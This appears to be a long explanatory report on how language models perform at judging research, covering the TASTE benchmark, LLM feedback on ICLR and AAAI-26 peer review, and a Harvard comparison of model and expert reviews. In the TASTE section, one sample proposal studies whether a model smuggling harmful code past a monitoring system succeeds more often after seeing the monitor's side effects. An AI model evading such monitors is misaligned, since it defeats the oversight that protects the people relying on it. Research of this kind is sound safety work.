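A draft can be free of mistakes and still repeat earlier work or answer a question that doesn't matter. To judge this, the reviewer has to assess the whole project, sometimes before the research has been done, which is a different task from rating the significance of one criticism.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Models were shown pairs of research proposals and asked which one an experienced researcher had scored higher. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

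### How researchers labelled the proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals in response to short research questions. It had derived most of these questions from proposals by human researchers. One proposal was to test whether a model trying to slip harmful code past a monitoring system would do better after seeing the system's side effects, such as delays.

Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, then judged the proposals:

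1. Four researchers each read three proposals for the same question. They scored each one from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher then revised their own scores.
3. Baig and colleagues looked for two proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. That researcher's preference became the label.
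4. They removed some pairs so that no proposal appeared more than ten times. Before this step, one proposal was in 40 of the 166 pairs.

If a strongly confident researcher scored three proposals 4, 3 and 2, only the proposals scored 4 and 2 would form a test pair. The process left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

The filters were necessary because the researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, their preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of the other two researchers only 53% of the time. After discussion, strongly confident preferences matched 68% of the time, and 83% when the scores were at least two points apart, though the 83% is based on 18 comparisons. The test therefore covers proposals on which a researcher had a clear opinion, and provides little evidence about closer choices.

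Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so to estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone who had not discussed it with the labeller. They then checked whether the proposal the labeller preferred had the higher score. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

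### How the models did

Each model received the researchers' scoring instructions and predicted which of two proposals a particular researcher preferred. It wrote a short explanation, then gave a probability that the first proposal had scored higher. Baig and colleagues averaged its answers over both orders of the proposals and over versions with and without the original research question.

Of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Some models that are very good at other work, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50%.

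The results also depended on the prompt. The table shows four versions, including one that asked for the model's own opinion instead of a prediction.

| Model | No instructions on scoring | Instructions | Instructions and example judgements | Instructions, own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% | 60% |
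| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% | 47% |

When Opus 5 gave its own opinion, it went from nine points behind Fable 5 to two points ahead. Examples of researchers' past judgements helped Kimi K3 but not Opus 5. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models often used the examples for crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a researcher liked.

The way Baig and colleagues chose the proposals may have made the test harder for models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and graded 80 proposals for each question, and the researchers discarded most of those it graded lower. Many of the remaining weaknesses were therefore ones Opus 4.6 had missed, and similar models may miss them too. Opus 4.6 scored 45% on the finished test.

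### What 92 pairs can show

A score of 60% means about 55 correct answers out of 92. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92), or 5.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The same calculation for the human estimate gives about 68% to 86%. The 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the researchers were probably better than Fable 5, but perhaps only slightly.

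These intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if the pairs were independent, when many share a proposal. Four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and humans about 70%. With so few pairs, chance could easily explain that gap.

It is also unclear whether any of the models beat guessing. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly the range that Baig and colleagues found. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just lucky. With more reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60% in the original test and from 46% to 58% in a harder version, where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions.

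### Scores below chance

Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with 41%. Guessing should get about half the pairs right, so a score as low as Gemini's needs an explanation.

Noisy labels are not enough to explain it. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the labels and the other researchers are each right 87% of the time. They would agree 77% of the time, when both were right (0.87 × 0.87) or both were wrong (0.13 × 0.13). On these labels, a perfect judge would score 87%, and a judge who was right 64% of the time would score 60%. Random errors in the labels pull every score towards 50%, so they lower a good judge's score but don't push a bad judge's score below chance.

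Bad luck is a more plausible explanation. A model that guesses at random on 92 pairs will score 41% or lower about 6% of the time. With 19 such models, there is about a two in three chance that at least one will score that low.

A model can also score below chance by consistently favouring something that the researchers don't. Baig and colleagues found one such preference. They told both the researchers and the models to judge a proposal's content and not how well it answered the research question. But when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' predictions still seemed to depend on how well each one answered it. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points, although this involved only 18 pairs.

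This habit may have lowered Fable 5's score a lot. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% is based on the same answers, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs.

The same thing could happen with an ordinary draft. If the town official tells a model that the council asked for ways to cut pollution, the model may praise the memo for answering the request without assessing whether electric buses are a good use of the money. The official could check how much the verdict depends on the request by submitting the memo again without it. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so anyone who asks a model to choose between two drafts should ask again with the order reversed.

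Another problem is that one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste. A model could do poorly on the test and still agree with a different group of researchers.

### Was the comparison fair?

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including time for discussion, while the models wrote little and could not search the web.

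Another reader pointed out that the researchers agreed better than chance only after talking to each other, which the models could not do. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. He thought letting a model reason for longer was a better test than having it imitate a discussion, but the experiment did not compare the two.

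The objection matters to a writer choosing between a model and a colleague. TASTE shows that a model is a poor substitute for experts who have read a proposal, discussed it and reached a firm view, but not that it is worse than one colleague's quick opinion, since the researchers' first impressions agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

### Why experts disagree

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause.

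| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different views of importance, feasibility and novelty, or of how to weigh them | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
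| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or unknown earlier work, and more careful reading or a literature search could settle them. Another 44% came from different expectations or values, which no passage in the proposal could settle.

This helps explain why a model can be good at finding mistakes and poor at judging whether a project is worthwhile. A reviewer can find the wrong sum in the bus memo with only the memo and some arithmetic. But the plan could still be a bad idea even if every figure were right. To judge whether the council should pursue it, the reviewer must know what the town has already tried, predict whether the buses will cope with the local hills, and decide whether cleaner air matters more than a more frequent service.

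Experts form these expectations partly from unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed. A model has less access to that knowledge, although it may have been trained on far more published work than any one expert has read.

### Is the work new?

Reviewer models have often paid little attention to novelty. Shin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models focused on technical validity at its expense, and Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 commented on the novelty of ICLR papers less than a tenth as often as human reviewers did.

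TASTE is a weak test of this skill. Its scoring instructions told researchers to mark down proposals that added nothing to a widely read paper, but the models had to recognise such proposals from memory. Baig and colleagues also favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, because these tended to be better. They note that this made the proposals less original, so the final set probably contained few radically new ideas.

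A claim that work is not new is easier to check than a claim that it is unimportant, if the reviewer names the earlier work. For example, a town official who is told that a proposal repeats one the transport department made last year can look up the earlier proposal and compare the two. So it makes sense to ask a model with web search for the three closest earlier works and what each leaves undone, instead of asking whether the draft is original. A search that finds nothing similar is only weak evidence of novelty, because the model may have used the wrong search terms or the earlier work may not be online.

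### Choosing a question and designing a study

In other recent tests, models propose research instead of reviewing it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models' ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Models also do well when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models with human experts on experimental research, where the problem is fixed and the model decides which experiments to run. The best model beat the expert baseline. A model can learn from the results of its experiments, but it gets no comparable feedback on whether the question was worth asking.

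*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that the distinction between questions and methods is less clear. It compares more than 90,000 model-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of computing later wrote. The models were better at finding the directions a research community was working on than at turning those directions into the concrete approaches it pursued.

A brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a mismatch, so matching what a community does is an imperfect test of judgement. But experts who did not know which proposals came from models also rated the models' proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, and the proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. Most of the models' unusual ideas were therefore probably weak rather than overlooked opportunities. A writer should be especially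 careful when a reviewer model recommends a completely different project, because the project may be well described but unlikely to work.

These tests get different results partly because they define good research differently. In 2025, *TastyBench* used how quickly a paper gathers citations. Models that read summaries of two papers were bad at predicting which would gather them faster. The researchers themselves doubted the measure, since a paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable. Human reviewers' scores in the NeurIPS experiment also did not predict later citations among the accepted papers, which is another reason to doubt the measure.

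### Do verdicts track the quality of finished papers?

Models appear to do better with finished papers than with proposals. ReviewerToo's default reviewer matched ICLR's decisions much more often than the baseline did, and the scores from Jiang and Ng's tool correlated with a human reviewer's about as well as a second human's did. A finished paper contains results, so the reviewer doesn't have to predict whether the idea will work.

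Those figures do not show that models recognise important research. A conference may reject a paper because its experiments are poor or its explanation is unclear, and a model can detect both without assessing whether the question matters. To test whether models recognise importance, researchers would need papers of similar technical quality but different importance, and experts who agree on which are more important. TASTE shows that such agreement is hard to get, even for 250-word proposals.

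## Two conferences put model criticism into live review

Most tests of reviewer models use papers that have already been accepted or rejected, but two conferences have used a model's criticism while people were still deciding which papers to accept. At ICLR 2025, the model criticised the human reviewers' work, so the drafts were the peer reviews. At AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, the model reviewed the papers themselves.

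### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

ICLR received 61% more submissions in 2025 than the year before, and authors at AI conferences increasingly complain about short, vague reviews. Thakkar and colleagues built a system that read a review alongside the paper and looked for three faults:

- Vague comments. If a reviewer complained that a table's numbers "are not described", the system might ask whether the problem was their meaning, their units or something else.
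- Misunderstandings of the paper. If a reviewer asked for a result that the paper already contained, the system could quote the passage and ask whether it answered the question.
- Unprofessional remarks, such as a comment that the authors are not fit to do research.

The system did not suggest new criticisms of the paper. It only asked reviewers to improve the ones they had made.

A single call to a model could not produce good feedback in the right format, so Thakkar and colleagues used five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with different instructions:

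1. Two calls each produce a list of suggestions from the paper and the review. Using two gives more variety.
2. A third call merges the lists and drops repetition.
3. A fourth checks quotations and factual claims against the paper, and removes petty suggestions.
4. A fifth puts the remaining suggestions into a standard format.

Language models then ran four *reliability tests* on the result. These blocked feedback that merely praised the reviewer, addressed the paper's authors instead of the reviewer, repeated the original comment or had the wrong format. After a failure, the program started again from the first step, and after a second failure it sent nothing. None of the tests checked whether the feedback was true. The program left that check to the fourth call, which used the same model that had written the suggestions.

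The process took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting their review and were free to ignore it. Only they and the conference's organisers could see it.

The instructions allowed the model to point out a misunderstanding only when it was certain and could quote the paper exactly, so it rarely did, and the vast majority of its feedback was about vagueness. In one exception, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The model pointed the reviewer to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The trial mainly tests whether a model can get reviewers to make their criticisms more specific. It provides much less evidence on whether a model can correct a reviewer who has misread a paper.

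### What changed because of the feedback

Before reviewing began, Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned each paper to one of three equal groups. They selected no reviews for feedback in the first group, half in the second and all in the third. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 in the control group.

Reviewers received feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. The model found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and the feedback on the remaining 829 failed the reliability tests. The revision rates given earlier, 26.6% with feedback and 9.4% in the control group, count only changes of more than a few characters.

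This comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out selected reviews that were already good but keeps similar reviews in the control group. Counting every selected review, whether or not it received feedback, is fairer. At least 22.4% of them changed, still more than twice the control rate, so the feedback clearly caused many reviewers to revise.

The other effects of random selection were smaller.

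| Outcome | Control group | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in a review's length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of authors' rebuttals | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' replies to the rebuttals | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The differences in length are statistically significant, so the feedback led to somewhat longer reviews and discussions. Thakkar and colleagues take the longer discussions as a sign that authors and reviewers were more engaged, but the extra length could also mean that authors had more requests to answer.

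The last row compares papers with no selected reviews to papers with at least one. The difference in acceptance rate is not significant, but with groups of this size, the results are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about three percentage points. Reviewers' average scores changed by about the same amount in both groups.

Being selected for feedback lengthened reviews by 14 words. Reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added 80 words, compared with two for those who ignored it, but reviewers chose whether to revise. Those who submitted early were more likely to revise, so the revisers may have been more conscientious to begin with. Authors also wrote longer rebuttals to the revisers (896 words, against 840 for reviewers who ignored the feedback), but they might have done so anyway.

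### Were the revised reviews better?

Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the model's 69,836 suggestions, or about 18%. Reviewers who revised their reviews adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received. The researchers counted adoptions using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers matched their own labels on 92% of 222 suggestions.

Reviewers could put a lot of thought into adopting a suggestion, or almost none. One reviewer had objected that some theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the model asked why this was a problem, the reviewer named two earlier papers that went beyond the assumption, which the model had not mentioned, and asked the authors to discuss the more general case. Another reviewer had complained that a paper tested only one kind of visual task. The model suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word.

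Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen only reviews whose writers had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore applies to reviewers who took most of the advice, and most reviewers who received feedback did not revise their reviews. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post by Zou and Thakkar on ICLR's blog, states that the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases without mentioning this selection.

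The comparison also included no revised reviews from the control group. People who revise without a model's help presumably usually improve their reviews too, and raters tend to prefer longer reviews. A blind comparison of final reviews from the two randomised groups would show how much the feedback improved the average review, but Thakkar and colleagues do not report one. These figures are from the 2025 preprint of the study, a version of which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026.

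A later experiment did compare review quality between randomised groups, though it tested a different kind of help. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some reviewers at ICML 2026 to one of two policies. The first banned language models. The second let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. Reviews under the second policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the *area chairs* who oversaw the reviewers rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The extra length explained part of this small difference. The policy had almost no effect on paper scores or decisions.

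The effect of using a model could be larger than the effect of the policy, because 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used one. Still, the result is a reason to expect a much smaller average benefit than the 89% figure suggests.

### What reviewers thought of the feedback

For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, respondents rated the feedback 4.51 for relevance and 3.88 for constructiveness. Only the relevance score differed significantly from neutral.

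Of the respondents, 78.4% said they had intended to revise and 56.9% said they had done so. The second figure is more than double the rate in the trial, so the survey probably attracted unusually engaged reviewers. The 19 who described their changes most often added explanations or examples, and next most often clarified their wording. One wrote that the changes affected the language "but not my decisions".

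Many reviewers found the suggestions too general. One complained that the system told reviewers to be more detailed but not how. Another, who had asked for an extra experiment and explained why it was needed, was advised to also ask why the authors hadn't done it. A third expanded a 200-word review to about 250 words but still didn't think the system was very useful. The model dated from June 2024, and newer ones may give more specific advice.

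These complaints point to a risk in asking a model to find vague passages. It can nearly always find something that could be more detailed, and a writer who adds the detail every time will end up with a longer draft but not necessarily a better one. In the bus memo, for example, explaining the batteries further would only make the recommendation that councillors need harder to find.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have needed less help or been more confident in their first version. The timing also discouraged revision, because the feedback arrived after reviewers had submitted their reviews and many considered the work finished. ICML authors received comments from Google's tool before the 2026 submission deadline, while they could still change their papers. A writer may likewise be more willing to act on criticism while the draft is still rough.

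### A model review for every AAAI-26 paper

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. The conference recruited over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that OpenAI's GPT-5 also reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, and that its reviews were clearly labelled as AI-generated.

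The review appeared in the first of two rounds, alongside at least two human reviews. It gave no score or recommendation, and it did not replace a human reviewer. Senior committee members could consider it when deciding which papers would advance to the second round. Authors whose papers advanced could reply to it as they would to any other review.

GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages. The later stages also received the results of the earlier ones.

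| Stage | What GPT-5 examined | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the gap in earlier research, and whether the evidence supports the main claims | None |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | None |
| Evaluations | Comparisons, data, measures and statistics | Python |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python |
| Significance | Novelty, and missing comparisons with published work | Web search |

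GPT-5 then combined its findings into a draft review. In a self-critique step, it checked the draft against the paper and listed unsupported claims, factual mistakes and unclear citations. Finally, it revised the review to fix them.

In early tests, GPT-5 misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. Biswas and colleagues therefore also gave it a text version, made with a conversion program that preserves the structure of equations and tables. A smaller model, o4-mini, checked the reviews for problems such as offensive language, bias and missing sections, and people inspected the ones it flagged. Because o4-mini did not have the papers, it could not check whether the criticisms were right.

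The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. The researchers checked the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews and found only one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue. They checked that the cited works existed, but not that each one supported GPT-5's point.

GPT-5 had instructions to ignore preprints and other work that had not been peer reviewed when it searched the web. This keeps out some poor sources, but AI moves so fast that the closest earlier work may exist only as a preprint.

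### The test on altered papers

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 make 783 altered versions, each with one new weakness. A judge model decided whether a review had identified the added weakness. Two people checked 40 of these decisions and agreed that 39 were correct.

The table shows the share of weaknesses found by a single prompt, by the stage that specialised in that kind of weakness, and by the final review.

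| Kind of weakness | Single prompt | Specialised stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The gain over a single prompt was largest for weaknesses in a paper's story, such as a claim that goes beyond the evidence. Each stage was also better than the other four at finding its own kind of weakness. A writer can imitate this by asking about, for example, the argument, the numbers and earlier work in separate passes.

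Combining the passes can lose some findings. The significance stage found 82 of the 154 significance weaknesses, but the final review mentioned only 69, so GPT-5 dropped at least 13 of them while writing or revising the review. ProReviewer had the same fault.

Some of the points the reviews left out may not have been worth mentioning. Two people independently examined a sample of 35 alterations and agreed that 22 were errors a review should mention and nine were minor. They disagreed about the other four. Of the seven that concerned presentation and significance, both accepted only three. A review would have lost marks for leaving out a trivial alteration, so the test may understate how well the system finds serious weaknesses. It may also reward a system for raising trivial ones.

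The test did not measure false positives or include human reviewers. There is some evidence that people would have found few of the errors in an ordinary review. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a planted flaw.

### How authors and committee members rated the reviews

After each round, AAAI invited authors and committee members to rate individual human and model-written reviews. They answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the model reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three. The table gives the size of the main differences.

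| Criterion | Better reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | Model | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | Model | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | Model | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | Model | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | Model | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
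| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

Respondents therefore thought that the model found more technical errors but also made more of its own, much like CriticGPT in its longer reviews.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the model reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Committee members saw them as a supplement to human reviews. While 46.6% agreed that the model had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Authors were divided on whether it had raised important points missing from the human reviews, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing.

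Only 13.8% of committee members reported that the model review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. A review can still help an author without changing anyone's verdict. Every paper in full review received a model review, so there was no control group for testing whether the reviews affected decisions. The pilot also did not measure whether authors changed their papers in response, so the ICLR trial is stronger evidence that criticism changes a text.

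In written comments, respondents most often praised the model's concrete advice on revision. Their main complaint was that it judged novelty and importance badly, followed by its focus on minor issues and the length of its reviews. They also reported factual errors and a shallow understanding of particular fields. Kim, Yoon and colleagues' scientists found largely the same weaknesses, as did the *TASTE* experiment. Some respondents worried that authors would start writing to please the model, and a draft's wording can sway reviewer models (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*).

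### How far to trust the survey

The survey was optional and produced 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about model reviews, so more than 90% of the 22,977 model reviews received no rating. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Of those who answered, 57.8% said they had expected the model reviews to be useful, although they answered this question after seeing the reviews.

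The mix of respondents also differed. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of model reviews, and committee members supplied the rest. This matters if authors rate reviews more harshly than committee members do. Suppose every author rated every review 0 and every committee member rated every review 1, whoever had written it. The model reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, giving the model a lead of 0.37 (figures are rounded) even though nobody preferred its reviews.

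Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing ratings within each group. Authors favoured the model reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the mix of raters doesn't fully explain the preference. The overall differences in the table could still be too large or too small.

Respondents also knew which reviews came from the model. This might have lowered ratings from people who object to AI in peer review and raised them from people who had expected little of it. Of the respondents, 55.6% said the reviews showed abilities beyond what they had expected from AI.

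Another difference is that the model did not recommend accepting or rejecting the paper. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors give lower marks to reviews that recommend rejection, so the lack of a recommendation may help explain why authors liked the model reviews so much. But resentment over a rejection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because authors rated the model reviews higher for thoroughness whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

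### A blinded experiment at NeurIPS

An experiment at NeurIPS 2026, led by Joydeep Biswas, could answer some of these questions. For each paper, NeurIPS planned to randomly assign each participating reviewer to work without a language model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance on how to use it. Area chairs would then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them.

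This design has the control group and blinding that the AAAI survey lacked, and a record of each conversation will show what reviewers asked the model to do. Reviewers and authors must all consent, so the results may not apply to people who would rather avoid such tools. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

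## Harvard's comparison with paid expert reviewers

Most reviewers for journals and conferences are unpaid and short of time, so a model that outperforms them may only be outperforming rushed work. Two Harvard researchers, King and Worthington, reported a tougher comparison in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (October 2026). They compared a model's reviews with those of experts whom a university service had chosen carefully and paid well, and judges nearly always preferred the model's. Much of the criticism since then has been about the judges.

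### The drafts and their reviewers

The papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists in the field pick a reviewer from another university, and neither the reviewer nor the author knows the other's identity. The reviewer must read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of advice on revising it. This advice matters more than a judgment of whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal, so the study is unusually relevant to a writer who wants criticism of a draft.

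The human reviews appear to have been good. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

The study covers 124 papers from 2019 to 2026. Ten of them had two human reviews, which makes 134 in total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on its highest reasoning setting, reviewed each paper under two conditions:

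- In the *matched* condition, it received the anonymous paper and rapidPeer's own guidelines for reviewers, and had no tools.
- In the *tuned* condition, it received a prompt written for the model and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

King and Worthington wrote the tuned prompt before any judging began and left the judging criteria out of it. Neither condition matched the human reviewers' exactly. The human reviewers could open a paper's supplementary files, which Claude did not receive. Claude's training data may have included research published after the draft, and King and Worthington tested whether this gave it an advantage.

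### The judges' verdicts

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each human review with Claude's review of the same paper. It ranked the two reviews overall, then in up to seven areas: theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It also scored each review from 0 to 10. Because the order of the reviews can affect a model's judgement, GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

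Claude's review won in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the preference changed with the order of the reviews, so no human review won. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that one of the study's charts appears to show 134 wins, but the difference hardly matters. Claude also had higher average scores in every area. King and Worthington had expected it to win only in some areas and only some of the time.

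Three former journal editors then each judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair. They preferred Claude's review in 26 of the 30 judgements (87%). If the judgements were independent, the true rate would probably be between 70% and 95%, but the uncertainty is larger because only three people made the judgements.

The sociologist Hendrik Erz thinks the near-perfect result is suspicious, since social scientists rarely find effects anywhere near that strong (*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, 2026). But a win rate measures how consistently a judge prefers one review, not how much better that review is. If every model review deserved 7.2 out of 10 and every human review 7.0, a perfectly consistent judge would choose the model's review every time. A small but steady bias in the judge would have the same effect, so we can't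 tell from the win rate alone whether the model's reviews are better or the judge is biased.

### Did GPT-5.5 favour a fellow model?

Using a judge from another developer reduces the risk that a model will favour its own text, but GPT-5.5 could still favour model-written text in general. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the model's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that Claude's reviews kept their lead.

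Rewriting a review changes its style but not its criticisms, and GPT-5.5 might also prefer a review because it makes the criticisms GPT-5.5 would have made. Heng Li makes a similar objection, writing that AIs "think alike" and citing *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 submissions to ICLR 2026. They turned each review into a list of numbers that reflects its subject and wording, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. The similarity between reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81 for humans and 0.88 for models. The models also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%. The models' scores correlated at 0.49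 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

These experiments compared models as reviewers, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 was biased as a judge. The nearest evidence on judging comes from Kim and colleagues' benchmark, where judge models agreed with each other far more often than with scientists about which criticisms were significant. King and Worthington's rewriting test might not rule out a bias of that kind.

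The areas that GPT-5.5 judged are also in dispute. Erz, who draws on other critics' reading of the study's appendix, objects that a language model generated them and that nobody checked them against areas chosen by people. If a model defines what makes a good review, other models may write one more easily. This matters less for the overall ranking, and the editors' preferences are evidence that the result does not depend entirely on a model's standards.

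### Longer reviews look better

Human judges have their own biases. For example, Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews in an experiment at NeurIPS and found that judges preferred the longer ones. The padding repeated the review's summary under other headings, copied the paper's abstract, and spelled out answers the reviewer had already given on a multiple-choice form.

The researchers randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. None had seen the original before. When the researchers compared every rating of a padded review with every rating of its original, the padded one scored higher 64% of the time, against the 50% they would expect without bias.

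Evaluators also rated the reviews on four specific criteria, using a five-point scale.

| Criterion | Increase due to padding |
|---|---|
| Covers everything it should | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its judgements | 0.31 |
| Shows understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

Padding had the largest effect on coverage, perhaps because a review that repeats the abstract mentions more of the paper. It also made reviewers seem to understand the paper better, though they had written nothing new about it. Even people who had overseen other reviewers at the conference rated padded reviews higher overall, by 0.39 points out of seven.

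Goldberg and colleagues warn in a later summary of the experiment that this length bias can distort comparisons between people and language models. It is less likely to explain the Harvard result, because Claude's reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length. The effect of length on Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators was also smaller than the Harvard editors' 87% preference. However, each of those evaluators saw only one version, and length may influence an editor more when a long review and a short one are side by side.

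The lesson for a writer is to judge a review by its individual criticisms. If a colleague and a model gave the town official the same five objections to the bus memo, but the model added a page of summary, the model's review would probably look more thorough.

### Checking the claims against the papers

King and Worthington acknowledge that overall quality scores may overrate reviews that are fluent but generic or poorly grounded in the paper.

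Models differ in how often their reviews point to specific parts of a paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT referred to specific figures, tables, sections and equations much more often than human reviewers did, while Llama rarely did so. Phrases of praise such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews of ICLR papers, compared with 16 of GPT's 50 and 44 of 192 human reviews.

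To test Claude's grounding, King and Worthington compared the claims in the matched and human reviews with the papers themselves. EconoTimes gives the counts.

| Reviews | Claims checked | Contradicted by the paper | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,039 | 57 | 5.5% |
| Human experts | 956 | 152 | 15.9% |

The human reviews contained about one wrong claim each, and Claude's contained about one in every two or three reviews. The 1,039 checks cover only 959 different claims, probably because ten of Claude's reviews each appeared in two pairs. Claude's reviews cited no invented sources, unlike the criticisms that GiveWell received a year earlier.

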